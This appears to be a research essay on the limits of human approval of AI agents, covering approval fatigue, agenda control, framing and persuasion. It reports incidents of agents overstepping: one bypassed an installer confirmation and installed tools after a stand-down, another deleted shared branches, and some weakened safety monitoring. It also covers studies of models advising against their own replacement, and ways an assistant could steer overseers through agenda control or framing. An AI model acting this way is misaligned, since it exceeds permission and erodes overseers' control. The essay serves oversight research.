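Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Good oversight requires attention, independent judgement and knowledge of the work. Long spells of approving wear down attention, and a person who leaves the work to an agent gets less practice in judging it. As the agent improves, she intervenes less often and loses touch with what it is doing. The cases that still need her are the rare and difficult ones, for which she is least prepared. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on approvals from tired people could make the problem worse.

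One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and cite a brain-wave study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. The study is weak support, since writing an essay is not much like overseeing an agent, and lower connectivity during a task need not mean a lasting loss of ability.

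Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that an explanation helps only someone who reads it and can judge it, and that a better interface does not make a tired person less tired.

The last objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations and safety frameworks already require oversight, and that a perfect agent is probably impossible because different users want conflicting things.

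Their paper brings together evidence from several fields but reports no new experiment. The evidence for a decline within a working session is reasonably good, and Anthropic's test adds to it. The evidence for lasting skill loss among people who oversee AI agents is weaker, because showing it would require following them for months or years. With their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", they may also be blaming oversight for an effect of no longer doing the work. An engineer who still diagnoses some outages without help might approve proposals for years and keep her skill. Several of their remedies fit this explanation, such as regular practice without AI and rotating people between tasks. They also suggest breaks, and having the overseer write down her own view before she sees the system's.

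### How far an approval reaches

A system can read even a careful approval too widely, and people rarely spell out the limits of what they approve. If the engineer approves a restart of one server on Monday, she has probably not agreed to restart the same server on Friday, restart a different one, or do whatever else might speed up the checkout page.

In one incident logged by Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a piece of software). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The reviewing model in auto mode makes similar mistakes. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user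 had said as consent.

A case at the University of Cincinnati shows how little it can take for an AI system to gain autonomy. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a research lab with several AI agents. The main agent had recommended installing a software tool, and an oversight agent objected that nobody had checked the tool's security. The head of the lab agreed to wait, the oversight agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

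Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked for any insights from the day. The agent pointed out a real configuration problem and presented the tool as the solution. He answered "continué", which in his usual mix of Spanish and English meant "keep talking". The agent replied, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and began at once.

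When the installer stopped to ask for confirmation, the agent reran it with an option that skipped the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's existing skills. The agent then installed another package for the whole machine and tried to run a command as system administrator, but the machine blocked the command. About twelve minutes after the conversation began, the head of the lab asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop. The oversight agent found and removed the machine-wide package the next day, but nobody discovered the 107 components until a forensic review days later.

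This agent had write access and no technical limit on the commands it could run. In a strictly proposal-only system, the head of the lab would have had to install the tool himself, so a stray "continué" would have installed nothing. In a looser system, the same mistake could happen if people give approvals in ordinary conversation. An approval button tied to one exact command would have prevented the mistake here. Cuadros and Maiga also recommend that software enforce earlier refusals, because the refusal in this case existed only as a message.

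They cannot tell from this single case whether the forwarded thread made any difference, because the agent already favoured the tool and had conflicting instructions, including one to be resourceful before asking. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the conversation, although the account relies mainly on logs. In October 2026, OpenAI likewise disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

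A refusal can be just as unclear, because refusing one command does not show whether the person objects to that command or to the whole approach. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

Users sometimes widen an approval without realising it. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this is nearly the same as allowing every command. A user may have created such a rule just to stop being asked about one harmless script.

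A command can do more than the person who approved it expected, even when the system runs it exactly as approved. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They give the example of a routine command to build a program from its source code, which can secretly read the user's login keys if an attacker has tampered with one of the program's components. The approval prompt shows only the build command. Unlike most of the problems with scope, this one is no smaller in the strict case, because an engineer who types the command herself sees no more of its effects than one who clicks Approve.

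### When acceptable steps add up

A person can approve every step of a task, each acceptable on its own, and still get a result she had ruled out. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

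This can happen without an attacker or write access. Suppose that on Monday the server assistant proposes copying last week's orders into a folder so that the engineer can investigate a payment fault. On Wednesday it proposes giving an outside contractor access to that folder, which also holds the error logs he needs. She makes both changes herself, and each is sensible on its own, but the contractor can now read the customers' home addresses in those orders. She examined each proposal, but on Wednesday she lacked the relevant fact that Monday's change had put the orders in the folder. In the earlier formula, *c* was high but *r* was low.

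To catch such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file came from. When an agent writes a new file, the monitor treats it as possibly containing material from everything the agent read to make it. Report.csv therefore still counts as raw invoice data, whatever its name. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares this history with what the user originally allowed. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the file as safe to send.

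They then tested how best to show this information to people. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four screens. With a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last screen organised the same facts as the log around a sentence stating the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. With this screen, volunteers approved 24.2%.

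Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it improved results by an estimated 8 further percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 20 points better to 4 points worse. People who saw the last screen also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for the conventional prompt.

These results support the view that better tools can help, but people found the work considerably more demanding with the last screen than with the conventional prompt, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. An engineer with a hundred proposals to review might not sustain that effort. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the summary was no better than the log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in both cases.

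## Choosing which proposals the overseer sees

An engineer who reads every report and understands the combined effect of every step can still only accept or refuse what the assistant proposes. Suppose the checkout page is slow because of one badly written database query. The assistant proposes restarting the server or doubling its memory, but never rewriting the query. She may know about the query, but she has no time to rewrite it herself, so she picks the better of the two proposals. The query stays as it is, although she never decided that it should.

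Choosing which proposals the overseer sees is agenda control, the power to decide which options people choose between, in what order they see them, and what happens if they refuse. Unlike persuasion, it works even if the overseer's beliefs and wishes don't change, so being hard to persuade does not protect her from it.

### Take it or leave it

The standard model comes from the politics of school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) imagine an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible and puts a single budget to the voters. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The voters cannot propose their own budget.

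The same reasoning applies to a single overseer. Suppose the assistant drafts a maintenance plan each week, and the engineer must approve or reject the whole plan. She thinks five changes a week is ideal, because fewer would leave faults unfixed and more would risk causing new ones. If she rejects the plan, she works unaided and makes only two changes. She dislikes going over her ideal as much as falling short of it by the same number. Two changes is three short, so she will accept a plan with as many as eight, which is three over. An assistant whose training has favoured long plans can therefore propose eight changes and have them approved.

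If her ideal is *i* and the fallback *d* is below it, the largest plan she will accept is

ceiling = 2*i* − *d*.

If she could manage four changes unaided, the ceiling would be only six. If she falls out of practice and can manage none, the fallback worsens from two to zero and the ceiling rises to ten, twice what she wants. The ceiling rises without anyone changing her mind, hiding anything from her, or giving the assistant more permission. If the assistant proposes a plan at the ceiling, accepting it is no better for her than rejecting it, so she gains nothing from having an assistant.

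The exact numbers depend on the assumption that she dislikes too many changes as much as too few. But Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that if the fallback gets worse for everyone, the official can get at least as much as before. In one of their examples, a highway department proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the old bridge's condition does not affect the best size for the new one. During an outage, an engineer might similarly accept a clumsy repair that she would refuse at a quieter time.

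A seemingly strict safety rule that nothing happens without approval can therefore leave overseers much worse off if they refuse a proposal. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same concern about "zero-base" budgeting, a plan in the US Congress to review government programmes from scratch every five years. If Congress could not do without a programme, the threat of a zero budget might strengthen the agency that ran it.

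They also found that voters can be better off if the official is allowed to impose some tax without asking them. In the maintenance example, suppose the company lets the assistant make four routine changes a week without approval. The fallback rises from two to four, and the ceiling drops from eight to six. The assistant has wider formal permission, yet the engineer ends up closer to what she wanted. This helps only if the four changes are safe and the company, not the assistant, chooses them.

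Oregon's school districts provided a test of the model. They could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, and this was their fallback if voters rejected a larger budget. Romer and Rosenthal describe the amount, in simplified form, as a base linked to the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% growth a year. A base of $10,000 would have grown to about $626,000 by 1987, but many districts had a fallback of zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set the fallback at the previous year's spending or higher. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

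If competition between proposals had given voters the budget that the typical voter preferred, a better fallback should have made no difference. However, this evidence comes from elections, and the officials involved plausibly wanted more money. An AI assistant might have the same power without consistently favouring bigger plans.

### Several proposals in a row

An assistant may make hundreds of proposals, and each approved change becomes the starting point for the next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that someone who makes successive proposals to a committee in this way can often get everything she wants.

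Their model has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the proposer suggests an alternative to the current default, and the option that wins a majority becomes the default for the next round. Only the final default takes effect. The committee members are sophisticated, meaning they look ahead and vote according to where each choice will eventually lead. The proposer cannot commit to future proposals.

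The theorem depends on a condition called manipulability. A choice is manipulable if, for every outcome except the proposer's favourite, there is another outcome that both she and a majority prefer to it. With enough rounds, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point if this condition holds, but not from every starting point if it fails. When there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two, one fewer round than the number of options is enough.

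An example from the paper, with the details changed to fit the online shop, shows how this works. Three people review the assistant's proposals for a maintenance schedule. Schedule D is in force, and there are three rounds. Their rankings, and the assistant's, are:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A | B | C | D |
| Engineer | D | A | B | C |
| Sales manager | B | C | D | A |
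| Security officer | C | D | A | B |

A majority of the three reviewers prefers C to D, the schedule they started with. A majority also prefers B to C, A to B, and D to A, so the group's preferences form a majority cycle even though each reviewer's are consistent. The assistant proposes C, then B, then A, and wins every vote, which leaves the reviewers with a schedule that all three like less than D.

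Even people who look ahead would allow this. If they refuse C in the first round, the assistant still has two rounds left, enough to move them from D to C and then to B. If they accept C, they end up at A. The engineer and the security officer both prefer A to B, so they vote for C. They would both rather keep D, but neither outcome of the first vote leads there.

Manipulability is common when a decision involves several issues. If people judge outcomes by their distance from an ideal point, manipulability almost always holds with three or more issues but usually fails with only one. Ali and colleagues point out that a proposer can therefore gain by adding an issue to a proposal, even one that is already settled to her liking. An assistant that combines speed, cost and security in one proposal might have more control over a review board than one that raises them separately. Earlier work they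 cite found that a proposer has much less power if the committee can reconsider indefinitely, so she may also benefit from inventing a deadline.

### One overseer and small steps

The theorem does not carry over to an engineer who decides alone, understands each proposal, and has stable and consistent preferences. Let *u*(*x*) be how much she values outcome *x*, and let *x*₀ be the current arrangement. She approves a change to *x*₁ only if she likes it at least as much as *x*₀, then a change to *x*₂ only if she likes it at least as much as *x*₁, and so on. After *n* approvals,

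*u*(*x*ₙ) ≥ … ≥ *u*(*x*₁) ≥ *u*(*x*₀).

So, unlike the three reviewers, she cannot end up with something she likes less than what she started with. This still holds if she looks ahead, because she can refuse every proposal and keep *x*₀. Manipulability also fails unless she and the assistant have the same favourite outcome, because she likes no other outcome better than her favourite.

Therefore, if the assistant can reach an outcome through small steps, it could also have reached it with one proposal. Small steps may even reduce what it can achieve. In the maintenance example, the assistant could get eight changes by proposing them all at once. If it first proposes three and these become the new fallback, the maximum falls to seven.

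Small steps can lead far only if at least one of the assumptions fails. For example, if the company dismisses the technician who used to do the work, the engineer can no longer return to the old arrangement, *x*₀, and refusing the next proposal becomes worse for her.

The overseer's preferences might also change as she gets used to each plan. Suppose her ideal number of changes moves halfway towards the number she last approved, while rejecting a plan still leaves her with 2 changes. If she approves 8 changes, her ideal rises from 5 to 6.5, and the most she would approve rises to 11. If she then approves 11, her ideal rises to 8.75, and the most she would approve rises to 15.5.

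Or the overseer might not notice small differences. If she only compares each plan with last week's, and one extra change is too small to notice, the AI can add one every week without the plan ever looking worse to her.

Finally, different people might approve different steps. In the table above, acting alone, the sales manager would approve the move from D to C, and the engineer would approve the moves from C to B and from B to A. Each has consistent preferences, yet together their approvals would move the shop to schedule A, which both like less than D. Rotating reviewers may reduce fatigue, but it makes this problem possible unless the reviewers keep track of the schedule in place before the earlier approvals.

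Some experimental evidence suggests that people are more willing to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which 52.8% of people who had carried out a small request agreed to a larger one, compared with 33.3% of those who had agreed to the small request but not carried it out, and 22.2% of those the experimenters had not contacted before. The effect might be stronger in the strict case, where the engineer makes the changes herself, because typing the command is more like carrying out a request, while clicking Approve is more like agreeing to one.

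Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined the results of many experiments. When both requests were for something helpful, such as promoting a blood drive and then donating blood, the first request increased compliance with the second by about 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They found no reliable sign that doing something bad leads people to do more of it. They left out requests with no moral content, which probably include most server changes, but earlier reviews they cite found the effect in the wider literature too. These experiments suggest that agreeing to one request can make people somewhat more likely to agree to another, but they do not show that the effect repeats at every step, as the runaway growth in the example above requires.

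### Whether models' advice favours AI

Agenda control is more worrying if the proposals consistently favour one outcome, such as greater use of AI. Several recent studies have looked for this kind of bias.

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models 100 prompts asking for top-five lists about investments, studies, careers and startups. About 75% of the lists included something related to AI, and that item usually came first. The share ranged from 41% for investments to nearly all the lists for studies and startups. The lists might be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The prompts also asked for the best or most promising current options, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

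Their test of salary estimates is more informative because it has correct answers. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI-related jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. All 11 models overestimated pay by more for the AI jobs than for their matches. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the estimates rose by about 10%, although the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. This is good evidence of a bias toward AI, but exaggerating what AI jobs pay is quite different from proposing that a company let AI make more decisions.

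Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, came closer to that question. They showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, then asked each model to bet on one of them. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better one in half the trials. In mid-2024, the models bet on the algorithm too often, for instance in about 70% of the trials about students' performance. Yet the same models gave human experts higher trust ratings when asked directly. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with newer models, which were better at picking the stronger predictor. Their bets favoured algorithms by a smaller, statistically borderline margin, but their direct ratings favoured algorithms more often than the older models' ratings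 had.

Models may also favour particular AI systems. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which model they were, sometimes falsely, then asked them for advice on security software, a medical chatbot and a job candidate, each linked to one of the models. The answers favoured the option linked to the assigned identity about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral barely changed this. The differences in ratings were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, so they would mostly matter when two options were close.

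*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects when models advised on replacing an AI system. Each model judged the same upgrade twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed successor. The successor scored higher on average, by up to five percentage points. In more than 40% of cases, 13 of the 23 models each advised keeping the old system when in its role but installing the successor when in the successor's role. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

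A model with a low rate can still give bad advice. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. A high rate could also come from a model playing the role it was given rather than from a goal of survival, and the scenarios were artificial. Still, a company that asks its server assistant whether to replace it has reason to get a second opinion, especially when the alternatives are only slightly better, since the bias was strongest in those cases.

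These studies mostly tested how models rate options that researchers supplied. The open-ended lists come closest to agenda control, but they were about careers and investments, not how to run a company's servers. Biased advice may also have little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, discuss it with another person, or not discuss it at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ. This is somewhat reassuring about persuasion, but less so about agenda control, which can affect people's choices even when advice does not.

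### Asking for other options

An engineer who suspects that something is missing can ask the assistant for alternatives. This may reveal the database query, especially if the assistant left it out by accident. But if the assistant also writes the alternatives, it still decides what she can choose from. In the maintenance example, it might add one plan with a single change and another with eleven. She likes both less than the plan with eight changes, so she still picks that plan, but now has the impression that she had a choice of three.

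Romer and Rosenthal attribute the official's power to "barriers to entry" in forming alternatives. If a colleague can draft a plan with six changes, one more than the engineer's ideal, the assistant cannot get more than six accepted. Even a poor plan from the colleague, with three changes, would lower the assistant's maximum from eight to seven. The colleague's plan limits the assistant even if the engineer doesn't adopt it, as long as she could.

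She could also edit the assistant's plan. If she can strike out any three of the eight changes, she gets her ideal number, and the assistant loses its power over the size of the plan. Claude Code users already have this kind of control when they reject a plan to ask for changes. But she can strike out only what is in the plan, so to add the query fix, she would have to think of it herself and either write it or ask for it.

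Another AI system could easily supply alternatives, and it might well suggest rewriting the query. It would be less useful where both systems share a bias. All 11 models in the salary test overestimated the pay of AI jobs, so a company wondering whether to automate less might do better to ask a person, preferably one who still maintains servers.

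## Framing and persuasion

Even if the engineer has every sensible option in front of her, the assistant's wording can affect which one she picks. Suppose a failing server holds 600 unfinished orders. A restart would save 200 of them and lose the other 400. A live repair, which leaves the server running, has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. The assistant proposes the live repair, and it could word the proposal in several ways:

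| | What the assistant writes | How it could change her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | "I recommend the live repair. The orders that a restart would save are all small, and it would lose all the large ones." | It gives her a true and relevant reason. |
| Framing | "If you restart, you will lose 400 orders. With the live repair, there is a one-third chance that you lose none and a two-thirds chance that you lose all 600." | Every sentence is true, but counting losses makes the restart look worse. |
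| Manipulation | "Customers blamed you personally after the last restart. Do you want to go through that again?" | It plays on her fear of blame, which has no bearing on which option is better for the shop. |
| Deception | "The live repair has never lost an order." (It lost several in March.) | It gives her a false belief. |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence people's beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. That definition would cover all four versions, so the table uses "persuasion" only for influence through relevant reasons. Framing presents the same facts in a way that changes a person's choice. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, and deception gives them a false belief.

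The categories overlap. If the assistant describes the options in terms of losses because this makes people more willing to gamble, the framing is also manipulative. One test is whether the engineer would object if she learned why the assistant chose those words. But the assistant may have had no purpose in choosing them, because training that rewards convincing answers could produce all four versions. The table therefore sorts the versions by their effect on the engineer, not by intention.

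### The same choice as a gain or a loss

The numbers in the server example come from the best-known experiment on framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

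In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives is √*n*. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2. If losing *n* lives is worth −√*n*, 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3. The same person therefore prefers certainty when she thinks about lives saved and the gamble when she thinks about deaths.

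If the two groups of students were otherwise alike, at least half of them would have chosen differently after reading the other version, even though they had all the facts. Wording could still determine half of the choices if *c* and *r* were both 100% in the earlier formula for A, the share of changes made without an informed decision. Framing can therefore give an assistant some real authority that the formula doesn't measure.

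Dividing up a decision can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3% did the opposite. The popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair is better by $10 in either case, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the options were presented in this combined form, everyone chose the better pair. An engineer who reviews two related changes as separate proposals could make the same mistake, even if each proposal is described accurately.

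Later experiments on the disease problem have mostly found a real but smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that 36 research teams repeated the experiment in 2014 and estimated the effect at 53% to 67% of its original size. Gaines's own version asked 1,000 Americans in 2020 about rules for reopening during the COVID-19 pandemic. The difference was only about five percentage points and could have been due to chance. But most of the 11 other pandemic results Gaines collected were at least as large as the 2014 effect.

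One objection is that the original wording, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the other 400, so readers might take it to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect survived more precise wording. FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2026 experiment in which the effect also persisted among 477 people who read complete descriptions of both options. A company could require its assistant to state both the orders saved and the orders lost for each option, but this would probably remove only part of the effect.

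### Persuasion through volume

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

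The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The assistant's report is more like a single message than a conversation. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. This implies that the messages alone moved opinions by about seven points.

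Facts, or apparent facts, worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

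The models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker that the researchers validated against professionals. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model, was told to provide facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling GPT-4.5 to provide facts lowered its accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. At 62% accuracy, a report with 25 claims would contain nine or ten errors for the engineer to find.

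The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A developer who rewards an assistant for convincing reports might therefore get less accurate ones, with errors that don't make them any more convincing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled people who had good reasons to try hard. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues together, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

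The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

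This is good evidence for the claim-density explanation, that more claims persuade more people, but it is not conclusive, because the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together. The reason more claims would help is also unclear. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That explanation would be the most worrying for approvals, because a forty-page report could then convince an engineer who had barely read it.

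### Convincing advice that changed little

Changing the opinion people report on a scale is easier than changing what they do, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with an AI model raised donations by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

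Maier and colleagues used larger stakes. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They rated the chatbot's advice highly, but pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to it, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without any advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, so volume alone does not always change behaviour.

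However, the chatbot raising money for Save the Children was instructed to persuade people to give, while the other was instructed only to advise them. The advising chatbot mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to decide for itself, it gave away the full £97 every time, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37.

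A server assistant could resemble either chatbot. It makes its own proposals, which is more like fundraising than giving neutral advice. But if training has taught it to please engineers, it might mostly propose what they already want, and its wording would then change few decisions.

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI models and people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. Because the studies compared AI with human persuaders, a difference near zero does not mean that AI fails to persuade. None of the studies used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, seven of the twelve comparisons involved single messages, so the advantage that AI models showed in the 2026 conversations may not carry over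 to written reports.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the task closest to approving proposals. In the study, 320 participants each made 20 decisions, such as whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o gave a prediction for each decision and was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been right.

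The explanations did not noticeably change people's accuracy, but people followed predictions more often when they came with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, although this was an exploratory finding. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down. An assistant might therefore win more approvals with a calm, plain report than with an insistent one.

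### From political opinions to approvals

Even if AI models can change political opinions, a server assistant's report may not be able to change what an engineer approves, because she differs from the participants in the political experiments in several ways.

One possible safeguard is that the person reviewing the AI's proposals is an expert. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, the AI models' lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Expertise does not seem to prevent framing effects either. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments in which 1,337 Norwegian professionals, including financial advisers and hospital leaders, made hypothetical choices about pensions, layoffs or pay. All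 four found a framing effect, even though every participant read both the gain and the loss version. Imagining the decision on behalf of a client or colleague made no consistent difference.

The engineer also decides repeatedly and soon sees the results, such as whether the checkout page has recovered, whereas a voter may never learn whether an opinion about housing policy was right. This feedback should help her, but Marusich's participants also got feedback and still followed more wrong predictions when they had explanations. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, but the engineer's feedback is less complete than theirs, because she often cannot see how the option she rejected would have turned out.

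She also can't count on persuasion wearing off in time. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading could stop the effects of many reports from adding up, but an approval takes effect immediately.

Her dependence on the assistant for facts makes the inference more worrying. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Claims about servers are often easier to check than claims about immigration, because the engineer can look for an error message in the log, but this helps only if she does look.

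Finally, she must approve or refuse, and a small change in her opinion affects that decision only if she was already close to her threshold for approving. Suppose she approves proposals when her confidence reaches 70 out of 100. A report that adds seven points changes her decision only on proposals that she would otherwise have rated between 63 and 70. Claude Code users already approve 97% of permission prompts, so better wording could raise that by at most three percentage points. They reject 39% of plans, so better wording could raise approval of plans by much more. Persuasion therefore probably matters most for proposals that people examine, and approval fatigue for those they approve without examining.

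Persuading an engineer to approve a repair is also different from persuading her to let the assistant make repairs without asking. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas and then chose between them. When deciding which to consult, people most often picked the adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They were more cautious about giving an adviser control. For new, hypothetical tasks, they rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, but 38% of the time when it would act for them. Appealing reasons may persuade people to consult an assistant without persuading them to give it wider formal permission.

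### How to measure the effect on approvals

A direct experiment would give working engineers a series of proposals, some with planted errors. For each proposal, researchers would write several reports that state the same facts in different words, such as a plain version, one that counts gains, one that counts losses and one that argues for approval. They would assign the versions at random, show the engineers the outcomes and continue for several weeks.

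Researchers would also need to count approvals of sound and flawed proposals separately. If the persuasive version increased approvals only of sound proposals, it would have helped the engineers judge proposals, but if it increased both equally, it would only have made the engineers more willing to approve them.

Hossain and colleagues' comparison of approval screens comes fairly close to testing framing, because two of the screens presented the same facts in different ways. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the screen that stated the combined effect than with the log. But that screen was meant to help people notice danger, not to win their approval, and the volunteers were not working engineers.

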